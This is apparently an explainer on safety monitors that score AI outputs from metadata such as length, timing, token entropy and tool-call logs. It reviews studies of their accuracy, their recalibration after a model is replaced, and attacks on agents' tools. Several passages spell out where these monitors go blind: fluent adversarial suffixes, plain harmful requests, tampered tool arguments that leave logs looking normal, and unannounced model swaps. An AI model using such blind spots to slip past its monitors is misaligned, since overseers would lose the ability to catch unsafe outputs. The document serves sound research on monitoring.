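# Safety monitors that read output length, timing and entropy, and what happens when the model is replaced

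## What is a metadata monitor, and how does it raise an alarm?

A safety monitor is a program that checks the outputs of an AI model, called the monitored model, while the model is in use and raises an alarm when an output looks unsafe. The alarm may cut the answer short, pass it to a slower and stricter check, or bring in a person. Many monitors read the text. A metadata monitor instead scores each output from measurements such as its length, the time it took or the number of tools the model called, and ignores what the text means.

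Most work on such monitors concerns large language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can call tools such as a search engine or a database. A monitor can measure the length, timing and entropy of the output without interpreting the text. These measurements depend on the task and on whether something has gone wrong, but they also depend on the model, which creates a problem for an operator who replaces the model and keeps the monitor.

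### What there is to measure

| Measurement | What it is | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Output length | Number of tokens or characters | Anyone who receives the answer |
| Time to first token, total time | Seconds from the request to the first and last piece of the answer | Anyone who sends the request, though network delay adds to the figure |
| Token probabilities | The probability the model gave to each token in the answer | Whoever runs the model; customers only if the vendor returns them |
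| Token entropy | How widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens | As above, and exactly only with the full set of probabilities |
| Repetition | Share of words or phrases that recur | Anyone who holds the text |
| Stop reason | A code for why the output ended, such as a length limit | Whoever runs the model, and customers of vendors that return it |
| Tool-call counts | How many tools ran, in what order, with what errors | Whoever runs the agent |

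Several of these arrive with every answer. The sample response in Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, includes a stop reason and two token counts with the text. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging what software does, has fields for token counts, the time to the first piece of the answer, stop reasons and tool calls, but none for token probabilities, entropy or repetition. According to its field list, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the output count includes reasoning tokens, which the model generates to work out an answer before giving it. The count can therefore mislead anyone measuring length, since even a two-line reply can have a very large one.

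Token entropy has an exact definition. If the model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy at that step is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

in units of bits. When one token is certain, H is 0. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit and eight give 3. A monitor might take the average over the answer, or the highest value in it. The model computes the probabilities anyway, so the measurement is cheap for whoever runs the model: *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) puts the added cost of exporting entropy at about 2.4%.

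Customers of commercial models often cannot get the token probabilities needed to calculate entropy. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for these probabilities unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none", and two of the models it covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not offer that setting. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers requests that developers send to Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the same option as "Ignored", so a program that asks for probabilities receives no numbers and no error. Access can also differ between neighbouring versions. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer tested four models and got the probability of the chosen token from all of them. Asking for two or more alternatives at each step worked on GPT-5.1 but produced a server error on the three later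 models. Calculating entropy requires those alternatives, and even a successful request returns only the most likely few, so the result is an approximation.

*Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (Xie, Song et al., 2024) sorts monitors by how much access to the model they need. Black-box monitors use only inputs and outputs, grey-box monitors also use limited internal information such as output probabilities, and white-box monitors use the model's weights or internal activity. Length, timing and tool counts are therefore black-box measurements, and entropy is a grey-box measurement.

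### From one answer to an alarm

In a hypothetical example, the operator of a customer-service assistant collects a reference set of 1,000 answers that people have checked and found harmless. These answers average 180 tokens with a standard deviation of 60, and their mean token entropy averages 0.50 bits with a standard deviation of 0.10.

A new answer comes in with 390 tokens and a mean entropy of 0.62 bits. The monitor converts each measurement into a distance from normal: (390 − 180) / 60 = 3.5 for length and (0.62 − 0.50) / 0.10 = 1.2 for entropy. It then reduces the two distances to one score. Suppose it keeps the larger, 3.5. The operator has already set a threshold by scoring the reference answers in the same way and finding the value that about 5% of them exceed, say 2.2. Since 3.5 is above 2.2, the monitor raises an alarm.

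The choice of threshold can carry a statistical guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control, which adds a small correction for sample size. If k of n harmless reference answers raise an alarm, the threshold is acceptable when (k + 1) / (n + 1) is no larger than the target rate. With 1,000 answers and a target of 5%, the operator may accept 49 false alarms but not 50. The average false alarm rate on future harmless outputs then stays within the target, provided that the reference and future outputs come from the same distribution. The calculation does not check this condition, and a new model can violate it as soon as it is deployed.

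Monitors can also run while the model is still producing output. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor raises the alarm at the first step where the signal falls below the threshold, since low values are the bad ones in their set-up. For agents, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) adds up small deviations from step to step, so a slow drift can set off the alarm even if no single step would.

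The assistant's monitor is a one-class monitor, which means the operator fitted it only on normal behaviour and it flags departures from that. A supervised monitor instead learns from labelled examples of normal and abnormal behaviour which combination of measurements separates the two. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of monitor from the same logs of agent runs and concluded that the one-class kind is more practical because labels are expensive. However, a one-class score measures only how unusual an output is, and many unusual outputs are harmless, while some unsafe ones look ordinary.

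### How to count a monitor's mistakes

Suppose people later label 10,000 of the assistant's outputs and find 9,900 harmless and 100 unsafe. The counts below, also invented, compare the threshold of 2.2 with a stricter one.

| Threshold | Harmless outputs flagged | Unsafe outputs flagged | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 495 of 9,900 | 60 of 100 | 5% | 60% |
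| 2.8 | 99 of 9,900 | 35 of 100 | 1% | 35% |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that raise an alarm, and the true-positive rate is the share of unsafe outputs that do. (Some studies call these the "false alarm rate" and "power".) The two rates at a chosen threshold are the monitor's operating point. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more misses. Because unsafe outputs are rare, only about one alarm in nine is real even at a false-positive rate of 5%.

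The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example contains 990,000 such pairs. If the unsafe output scores higher in 841,500 of them, AUROC is 0.85, whichever row of the table the operator picks. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Researchers like the measure because they can compare detectors without arguing about thresholds. But an operator has to use a particular threshold, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that this threshold is set correctly.

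### Where metadata ends

Some detectors need little compute but are not metadata monitors, and others combine metadata with content. A list of refusal phrases ("I can't help with that") is probably the hardest to classify. It is better seen as a very crude content monitor because, although the program only compares strings of letters, somebody chose those strings for their meaning.

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Because the numbers encode meaning, an embedding counts as content rather than metadata, even though the monitor receives only numbers. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, makes the same distinction, with one set of features for tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of each call's arguments, and another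 for embeddings of the arguments and responses.

A probe is a small classifier that runs on the monitored model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers. It doesn't read the text, but it needs access to the model's internals, and the activations contain a good deal of information about the text's content. A second model that reads and judges the answer is the most straightforward kind of content monitor.

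Some stop reasons are not pure metadata, because they reflect a judgement about content. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists codes for an output that hit its length limit, a tool call and a refusal, among others. Counting the first two involves no judgement about content. But customers also receive the refusal code when Anthropic's safeguard classifier blocks a request, and a monitor that counts such refusals is reusing a content monitor's verdict.

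Two of the studies above test monitors that use more than metadata, so their results are evidence about mixed monitors. Pathak and colleagues extract 16 features from each run, mostly token counts, timings and the path through agents and tools, but also some that describe the prompts. Dubey feeds the monitor output length, response time, tool use and token probabilities, plus 32 numbers computed from the three-letter sequences in the text. Computing those numbers doesn't require a language model, but they do change with the wording.

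### Why operators settle for metadata

Using a second model to check every step means running that model each time. Dubey's monitor scores a step in about 200 microseconds, and collecting the measurements takes a median of 674 more, so the whole check takes less than a millisecond.

Monitoring a model through its own token probabilities avoids running a second model, but it can miss more errors. Schirmer and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematics problems that Mistral-7B, a small open model, had tried to solve. At a false-alarm setting of about 30%, a monitor that used a second model's step-by-step grades caught over 90% of the wrong solutions. When it used the solver's own token probabilities instead, it caught around half.

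Privacy and storage are also reasons to monitor metadata rather than text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that logging tools should not record prompts and answers by default, because they are sensitive and often large, but should let users turn recording on. The tools still log token counts, stop reasons and tool names. An operator who keeps the default can therefore run a metadata monitor over last month's traffic even though the text wasn't saved. This reason is weaker for live monitoring, since software can check a text and then discard it.

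Dubey concedes that activations work better than metadata for anyone who holds the model's weights, but argues that everyone else has no alternative to metadata. That is slightly overstated, because a customer without the weights still has the answer and can pay to have another model read it. For that customer, metadata is the only option when cost or privacy rules out using a second model.

### What it means to replace the model

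Model substitution is any change to the monitored model while the monitor stays the same. The simplest case is a new version, and the customer does not always choose when to switch. OpenAI, for example, announced shutdown dates of 23 July 2026 for gpt-5.1-codex and 10 August for gpt-5.2-chat-latest. An operator may also move to another vendor. The model can also change through an alias, which is a general name that the vendor points at a specific model. For instance, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. If a vendor points an alias at a different model, the model changes without any change in the customer's code.

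Routing sends individual requests to different models. With Anthropic's server-side fallback, a request that the first model declines runs again on another model within the same call, and the response identifies the model that answered. Anthropic's chat product does something similar by default and shows the user a notice, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. So one day's log can contain outputs from two models, all checked against a single threshold. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model the customer requested and the model that responded, which lets an operator spot a substitution if the vendor reports it, but some substitutions are not announced.

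Quantisation is the least visible kind. The host stores the model's weights with fewer digits so that the model runs faster or on cheaper hardware. The model may keep the same name while its output probabilities shift slightly.

After the model is replaced, the monitor can fail open, letting through more than the operator intended, or fail closed, flagging more than intended. The usual remedy is to recalibrate the monitor by setting its threshold or normal baseline again from the current model's outputs.

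### Three things that studies call failure

In some papers "unsafe" means harmful content, such as abuse or help with a crime, and in others it means a wrong answer. Schirmer and colleagues use one label for both, and Xie and colleagues count even translation accuracy as an aspect of safety. But an output can be harmful without being wrong, like accurate instructions for making a poison, or wrong and mostly harmless, like an arithmetic mistake in a homework problem. A monitor that has been shown to detect arithmetic mistakes therefore needs a separate test to show that it detects poison instructions.

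The third outcome is an agent that has strayed from its task. Sometimes an attacker is responsible, as in the sessions that Zavrak studied, where someone had tampered with the inputs or outputs of the agent's tools. Often there is no attacker, and the agent repeats itself, accumulates tool errors or drifts from its goal. Pathak and colleagues call such breakdowns "silent failures" because the run ends without an error message. A monitor can also stop detecting anything without giving an error, but that is a separate fault.

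## What do the length, timing and entropy of an answer reveal about harm?

Length, timing and entropy can reveal harm only if harmful answers tend to be longer, slower or less predictable than harmless ones. The clearest reason to expect a difference is that a chat model trained for safety usually refuses a harmful request in a sentence or two, whereas a model that complies has to write out the instructions.

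### Length of a single answer

Among answers to harmful requests, length may show whether the model complied. In ordinary traffic, length is a much weaker sign of harm, because most long answers are replies to harmless requests.

Suppose 10,000 requests reach an assistant and 100 of them are harmful. The model refuses 80 of those and complies with 20. It also answers 9,700 harmless requests and refuses the other 200. Every refusal has 20 words and every answer has 200. If a researcher tests the monitor only on the harmful requests, length separates the 20 unsafe answers from the 80 refusals perfectly, and AUROC is 1. On all 10,000 requests AUROC is 0.51, because nearly all the harmless outputs are as long as the unsafe ones. Any length threshold that catches the 20 unsafe answers also flags 97% of the other outputs.

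Length is also a poor indicator of harm among refusals. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on different kinds of refusal, then gave each version the same 520 harmful requests. They used one AI judge to classify answers as refusals or not, and compared the length of each refusal with its harm score, from 1 (safest) to 5.

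| Refusals used in training | Answers judged to be refusals | Mean length in words | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentences | 315 | 17 | 1.09 |
| An existing chat model's usual replies | 331 | 26 | 1.05 |
| Explanations of why the request is harmful | 352 | 71 | 1.09 |

The refusals ranged from 6 to 95 words, and longer ones scored as slightly more harmful (r = 0.208). Length accounted for about 4% of the variation in harm scores. The scores also varied little, because 96.3% of the refusals had the safest score. The average refusal from the third version was four times as long as the first version's and no more harmful. So the length of a refusal depends heavily on the developer's training examples, which a monitor's operator usually can't see.

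Zhang and colleagues were checking whether their judge favoured long answers, not building a monitor. They stopped every answer at 100 tokens, so their figures can't show how much longer a harmful answer would have been if the model had finished it.

A short answer doesn't prove that the request was harmful. On a separate set of prompts, the version trained on stock sentences refused 76% of the unsafe requests but also 9.2% of harmless ones that only sounded sensitive. A sudden rise in short answers may still help an operator notice that many people are asking for things the model won't provide, but in most of those cases the model's own safeguards worked.

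Response length weakly predicts factual error. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, fabricated answers tended to be longer than correctly recalled facts, and length alone detected them with an AUROC of 0.63, where chance is 0.5.

### Length of a conversation

Some attackers spread a harmful request over several messages, each going a little further than the last. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, studied whether the early course of such a conversation predicts if the attack will succeed. They used a program to run 7,525 attacks on four models, and another model judged that about 70% of the attacks had reached their goal.

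The researchers turned each message into a list of numbers representing its words or meaning, so that a conversation became a path through space. They then measured the path's length, speed and changes of direction. This is a content monitor because it uses these numbers, but most of its performance came from the number of turns (each turn is one user message and one reply), which is pure metadata.

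At first, simple classifiers predicted attack success with an AUROC of 0.991 because of the attack program's stopping rule. The program stopped as soon as an attack succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, and gave up after eight. Every failed attack therefore had eight turns, so the turn count was almost enough to predict the result. Removing it from the classifiers made no difference, because the path gets longer with every message and its total length still reflected the number of turns.

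Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the conversations that had lasted at least six turns and cut each to its first six. AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, and only about three in ten of the predicted successes were real. The remaining signal appeared early, with an AUROC of 0.61 after two turns. Llama Guard 4, a model that reads messages and judges whether they are harmful, scored 0.57 on all six turns and no better than chance on the first four.

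The researchers also estimated how much of the original result came from length. They assumed that scores for successful and failed attacks follow two bell curves of the same width. The distance d′ between the curves, measured in standard deviations, is then related to AUROC by

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to d′ = 3.35, and 0.70 corresponds to 0.74. If length and the shape of the path contribute independently, their squared distances add up, so length accounts for (3.35² − 0.74²) / 3.35², or about 95%. This is only a rough estimate, because the two AUROC values come from different sets of conversations. The published percentages imply that the six-turn set kept about one in eight of the successful attacks, since the others had already finished.

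All 7,525 conversations were attacks, so the study measures how well a monitor can predict which attacks succeed. It does not show how well a monitor could distinguish attacks from ordinary chats, many of which also end after three turns. Length is also an awkward signal, because a short conversation indicated harm here, whereas when a monitor reads a single answer to a harmful request, a long reply is more worrying.

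### How to test whether a score only measures length

Cutting everything to the same length is a good check, but it throws away data. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, used partial correlation instead. They wanted to predict whether a short answer to a factual question was correct, and their score depends on how certain the model was about the first meaningful token of the answer:

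φ = 1 − H / log K

Here H is the entropy over the K = 100 most likely tokens. The score is 1 when the model puts all the probability on one token and 0 when it spreads it evenly over all 100. Across three small models and two sets of questions, AUROC averaged 0.82. But wrong answers also tend to be longer, so the score might have been measuring length indirectly.

To find out, the researchers first computed the ordinary correlation between score and length, then the correlation that remains once correctness has been taken into account. With s for score, l for length and c for correctness, the second quantity is

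r(s,l given c) = [r(s,l) − r(s,c) × r(l,c)] / √[(1 − r(s,c)²) × (1 − r(l,c)²)].

In an invented example, the correlation is −0.20 between score and length, 0.50 between score and correctness, and −0.36 between length and correctness. The partial correlation between score and length, controlling for correctness, has a numerator of −0.20 + 0.18 = −0.02 and a denominator of about 0.81, which gives about −0.02. In this example, score and length are related almost entirely because both are related to correctness.

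Gabriel and Wang got a similar result on PopQA, one of their two question sets, where the correction shrank the correlations with length from between −0.13 and −0.16 to between −0.02 and −0.04. The correction did less on the other set, TriviaQA. Llama's correlation went from −0.23 to −0.18 and Mistral's from −0.25 to −0.17, so the score still partly tracks length for those two models.

Someone testing a safety monitor probably cares more about the reverse calculation, which tests whether the score still tracks harm among answers of equal length. It uses the same formula with length and correctness swapped, and with harm in place of correctness. With the invented numbers, controlling for length lowers the correlation between score and correctness only from 0.50 to 0.47. Partial correlation removes only linear effects, though, and a monitor's score may depend on length in a more complicated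 way. The simplest precaution is to report the AUROC of length alone next to the monitor's.

### Response time

Response time has three main parts:

total time = waiting time + prompt processing time + number of tokens × time per token.

The waiting time depends on how many other requests the server has. Prompt processing takes longer for long prompts, and the last part grows with the length of the answer. Some invented figures show how these parts combine:

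| Case | Waiting | Prompt | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of 20 tokens, quiet server | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 s | 0.9 s |
| Ordinary answer of 180 tokens, quiet server | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 180 × 0.02 = 3.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Unusually long answer of 390 tokens, quiet server | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 390 × 0.02 = 7.8 s | 8.3 s |
| Ordinary answer of 180 tokens, busy server | 2.0 s | 0.3 s | 180 × 0.03 = 5.4 s | 7.7 s |

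When the server is quiet, total time adds little information beyond length. An ordinary answer on the busy server takes almost as long as the unusually long one did on the quiet server. A monitor that uses both length and total time would therefore count length twice for most of the day and raise extra false alarms at peak hours.

An operator can remove the effect of length by subtracting the time to the first token from the total time and dividing the rest by the number of remaining tokens. The resulting time per token depends mostly on the hardware and how many requests are sharing it. The time to the first token might be more informative, because it includes any private reasoning the model does before answering. The model may reason for longer when a request is borderline, but it would also do so for a difficult mathematics problem. If the vendor counts the reasoning tokens, the count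 already contains this information.

None of the studies in this section tested whether response time predicts harmful output. Xie and colleagues list times in seconds in their comparison of monitors, but those are the times the monitors took to run. So far, only plausible mechanisms support treating response time as a sign of harm in a single answer.

### Entropy of the answer

Entropy is the most promising of the three measurements because it isn't simply a count of how much the model wrote. The formula from the previous section is easy to apply to small cases. Suppose that in the middle of a stock refusal the model gives four possible next tokens the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Then

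H = 0.043 + 3 × 0.066 = 0.24 bits.

At the start of a story the probabilities might be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 instead, which gives

H = 0.53 + 0.52 + 0.46 + 0.33 = 1.85 bits.

Entropy could be linked to harm in at least two ways. Refusals are repetitive, so they should have low entropy. Zhang and colleagues found that half of one chat model's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary requests appeared in about 1% of answers. A model under attack might also give substantial probability to both refusing and complying, which would raise the entropy of the first few tokens. But there is no obvious reason for entropy to be high while a model writes something harmful that it has learned well.

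Xie and colleagues provide a direct test on harmful output. They had four models of about 7 billion parameters continue 2,400 pieces of text, half of them toxic, and used Google's Perspective tool to label the continuations as toxic or not. These are their AUROC values for average entropy, next to those for a monitor that raised alarms at random:

| Model | Average entropy | Random alarms |
|---|---|---|
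| LLaMA | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA2 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Alpaca | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna | 0.77 | 0.57 |

Random alarms should score 0.5, but they scored 0.56 to 0.58, so all the scores in the table are probably a little inflated, and on three of the four models entropy beat chance by less than it appears to. The study dates from 2024 and the models are even older, so it is better evidence that the link can exist than of how strong it is today. It also looked only at rude text, which is one kind of harm.

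The evidence on wrong answers is stronger. In *REWIND* (2026), a study of errors in reasoning, incorrect answers had a mean token entropy of 0.371 and correct ones 0.177. Entropy separated the two with an AUROC of 0.746, close to the 0.757 that *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* gives for fabrication. *REWIND* also compares right and wrong answers to the same question, and the wrong ones had the higher average entropy 88% of the time. That is well above 0.746, but a live monitor can't make this comparison because it receives only one answer to each question. Some questions also produce high entropy whether or not the model gets them right.

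The relationship can also reverse. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, the citations that models invented had lower entropy than the real ones they gave, presumably because the familiar format of a citation is easy to complete. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which measures how AI systems perform on reasoning problems, found that many of Gemma-4-31B's wrong answers were long and had low entropy when it answered directly, without tools. With one of the software frameworks that let the model use tools, wrong answers had higher entropy than correct ones. A monitor that flags high entropy would have missed many of the errors in the direct setting.

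Averaging entropy is part of the problem. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) analyses 45.9 million tokens from three reasoning models. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. Most of the total came from a small number of tokens, mainly words where the reasoning moves from one step to the next. Average entropy therefore roughly measures how often the model changes direction, so a model that pauses to reconsider will score high even if its subject is harmless.

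### Entropy of the prompt, token by token

A monitor can also track entropy from one token to the next instead of averaging it. Two detailed studies of this idea measure entropy in the prompt rather than the answer. A model computes next-token probabilities at every position of the prompt, so entropy is available before the model generates an answer.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for attacks in which a search program finds text that makes the model comply when added to the end of a request it would otherwise refuse. Early versions of this text looked like gibberish and were easy to spot. Newer versions read fairly naturally but often keep entropy slightly raised for many tokens in a row.

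Their detector uses a cumulative sum, a method that factories have long used to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. It has four steps:

1. Calculate the entropy of every token in the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator places before each user's message. Take the median as the normal level. For the normal spread, take the median distance from that level and multiply it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation.
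2. For each token of the user's message, subtract the normal level from the entropy and divide by the normal spread. Call the result Z.
3. Keep a running total W, which starts at 0. At each token, add Z and subtract a fixed allowance k. If the total falls below 0, set it back to 0.
4. Raise an alarm when W reaches the threshold h. The extra text probably began just after the last token at which W was 0.

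Here is an invented message of eight tokens, with a normal level of 2.0, a normal spread of 0.8, k = 0 and h = 4:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Z | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| W | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

The detector raises the alarm at token 7 and estimates that the attack began at token 5. No token is more than 2 spreads above normal, so a monitor that checked tokens one by one would need a very low threshold to detect anything.

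Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on six open chat models, each with 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts. They chose harmless prompts that matched the more natural-sounding attacks in perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model on average. As intended, average perplexity separated attacks from harmless prompts about as well as chance, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51. The cumulative sum had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.91.

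The cumulative sum contributes more to this result than entropy does. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were real. On LLaMA-2-7B, switching from a method that looks only at the most extreme token to the cumulative sum raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82 for entropy. For token loss, which measures how unlikely each actual token was, the switch raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.87. Token loss worked better, but the researchers kept entropy because they could take its normal level from the system prompt.

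There were still many false alarms. On LLaMA-2-7B, at the threshold with the best F1, about 20% of the alarms came from harmless prompts, even though half of the test prompts were attacks. Given the F1 score, this implies that roughly one harmless prompt in five raised an alarm. The harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, so the detector might do better on ordinary traffic, but an operator could hardly block users based on its alarms. The researchers suggest using the detector to decide which prompts a slower content monitor should read. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4% of them attacks, this avoided up to 42% of the calls to the content monitor with no loss of F1.

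Length may also matter here. With k = 0, W falls only on tokens of below-normal entropy, so a long harmless prompt has more chances to reach the threshold than a short one. The harmless prompts were matched to the attacks by perplexity, which doesn't guarantee similar lengths.

A more basic limit is that the detector responds to the added text, not the harmful request. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that plain requests, whether normal or malicious, have entropy similar to that of the system prompt. A plain request for something dangerous will therefore usually go undetected, and the model has to rely on its own training to handle it. *TERM* (2026) describes a defence that uses a different signal, accumulated while the model writes its answer. The signal measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. Harmless prompts can activate it too, so the defence uses it to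 set the strength of a correction rather than to decide whether to refuse.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) studied plain harmful requests. The researchers took the activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and converted them into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They then compared a prompt's average entropy with its entropy trend. Their best measure of trend, monotonicity, is the share of token-to-token steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. They had to determine that direction for each model.

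For one pair of harmful and harmless datasets, average entropy had an AUROC of 0.67 on Llama, 0.89 on Qwen and 0.62 on Gemma, while monotonicity scored 0.97, 0.94 and 0.74. According to the abstract, average entropy carries "little discriminative signal". That is fair for the middle of the network, but in the appendix, average entropy at the last layer tested scored 0.91 on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen over six pairs of datasets. This was about as well as monotonicity did there, though average entropy scored only 0.64 on Gemma. These figures may overstate how well average entropy works, because the appendix seems to use whichever direction, higher or lower, better separated harmful from harmless. One trend measure scores 0.458 in the main text but 0.553 in the appendix.

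The last layer matters because it produces the probabilities that a metadata monitor can use. Anyone with access to the middle layers has the model's weights and could run a probe on its activations instead.

It is also unclear how much of the signal reflects harm. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, which may differ in length and style, and Nikolenko and colleagues leave a comparison with a length-only detector to future work. They also did not check whether any prompt led to a harmful answer. When they replaced the harmless prompts with ones that resemble harmful requests, such as a question about disposing of hazardous medical waste, the average AUROC for monotonicity fell from 0.94 to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen, and from 0.76 to 0.44 on Gemma. Values below 0.5 mean that the detector usually ranked the harmless prompt as more suspicious than the harmful one.

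Some of this drop may come from doubtful labels, because the "harmless" examples in the appendix include a request for an email that asks someone for their login details. The researchers attribute the drop to overlap between the two kinds of prompt and regard it as a limit of the method, since typical users make routine requests. But users at a hospital, a law firm or a security company would send prompts of this kind every day.

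## What does the metadata of an agent's run reveal?

An agent's run produces more metadata than a single answer does, because every step adds an entry to a log. This metadata reveals loops and repeated errors well, but it reveals much less about attacks that change what the agent reads or sends. Some of the high scores in the literature also depend on how researchers built, labelled or divided their test data.

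### What the log contains

Besides token counts and stop reasons, a log in OpenTelemetry's format can hold the name of each tool the agent called, how long the call took and the type of error if it failed. It leaves out the call's arguments and result unless users turn these fields on.

*TraceLab* (2026), a study of the computing load that coding agents create, illustrates what remains of a run's record without the text. Its public log leaves out the users' messages and the tools' inputs and outputs but keeps their character counts, along with token counts and timestamps. Agents averaged about eight steps and 11 tool calls per request.

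Suppose a user asks an office assistant to email the March report to a colleague. Here are three invented runs:

| Run | Tools called | Tokens written | Duration | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | search, read file, send email | 310 | 9 s | 0 |
| Loop | search (9 times), read file, send email | 1,450 | 41 s | 6 |
| Tampered | search, read file, send email | 312 | 9 s | 0 |

In the second run, the agent kept searching for a file name that didn't exist, and this is visible in almost every column. In the third, an attacker changed the file name in the arguments, so the agent sent the salary list instead of the report. The log looks normal because the agent used the same tools in the same order. A falsified result can be just as hard to see. If an attacker changes the answer of a security check from "false" to "true", the result gets one character shorter. The agent may then call different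 tools, but the monitor can notice this only if it knows which tools were right for the task.

### Long runs and error cascades

Agents' failed runs tend to be longer than their successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that the failed runs of three coding agents were 12.6% to 82.5% longer, depending on the agent and the test set. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 programming tasks and found that every agent's failed runs were longer on average, by between 14% and 112%.

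They also measured the effect with Cliff's delta, δ. This takes all pairs of one failed and one successful run, and subtracts the share in which the successful run is longer from the share in which the failed one is. It converts directly to AUROC:

AUROC = (1 + δ) / 2.

The values of δ ranged from 0.17 to 0.57, so length alone would detect an agent's failures with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.78.

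The pattern reverses when different agents attempt the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. Mehtiyev and Assunção argue that this happens because length reflects both the task's difficulty and the agent's ability. A monitor of one agent can still use length to predict failure without identifying why long runs fail. But if the operator switches to a more thorough model, runs may get longer because the agent is doing better work, and the monitor would treat the extra length as a sign of failure.

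Error counts can distinguish successful runs from failed ones of similar length. On one task, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions, made a single edit and fixed the bug. Another, using GPT-4 in the same software framework, took 36 actions, produced 28 syntax errors and failed. Most cases are less clear, because 71% of the successful runs in *Failure as a Process* (2026) recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries were much shorter than failed ones, so a long series of errors is probably a better warning sign than a single error. These studies all measured whether the agent completed its task, and an agent can complete a harmful task without errors.

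### Attacks on an agent's tools

Zavrak tested whether metadata reveals deliberate attacks, using runs from the public benchmark *RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025). *RAS-Eval* has 80 tasks for agents with tools such as calendars, files and databases, and 3,802 attacks that replace a tool's arguments, its result or both. After dropping runs without tool calls, Zavrak had 605 harmless runs and 3,797 attacked ones.

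For each tool call, the metadata detector received the tool's name, the length of its result and a hash of the arguments, which is a number from 0 to 9,999 calculated from their text. Changing one letter of a file name usually produces an unrelated number, so the detector could use hashes to guess that two calls had identical arguments, but not that they had similar ones.

When Zavrak trained the metadata detector on some tasks and tested it on others, its AUROC was 0.640. With text embeddings of the arguments and results instead of metadata, AUROC was 0.917. The 0.640 is an average over three random splits of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.106, and each test covered only about 16 tasks. Metadata might therefore be anywhere from nearly useless to moderately useful on new tasks, but it did clearly worse than text.

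According to Zavrak, metadata did badly because the attacks mostly changed the content of the calls rather than which tools the agent used. This is probably only part of the explanation. In Fu and colleagues' results, agents left out at least one required tool in 76% of attacked runs, compared with 25% of normal ones. The two groups had different mixes of tasks and models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that attacks often change the sequence of calls. But to detect a missing call, a monitor needs a list of the calls the task requires, which it doesn't have for a new task.

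Small changes to the arguments were hard to detect even from the text. In one of Zavrak's tests, the embedding detector caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and results but only 37% of those that changed arguments alone.

A detector could also have scored well by recognising GLM-4-Flash, because that model produced all the attacked runs, while the harmless runs came from eight models. Zavrak checked for this shortcut by training a classifier on the metadata of harmless runs to identify those produced by GLM-4-Flash. The classifier's AUROC was 0.41, no better than guessing, so the metadata detector probably didn't use the shortcut. Zavrak acknowledges that the text embeddings might still have picked up the model's style.

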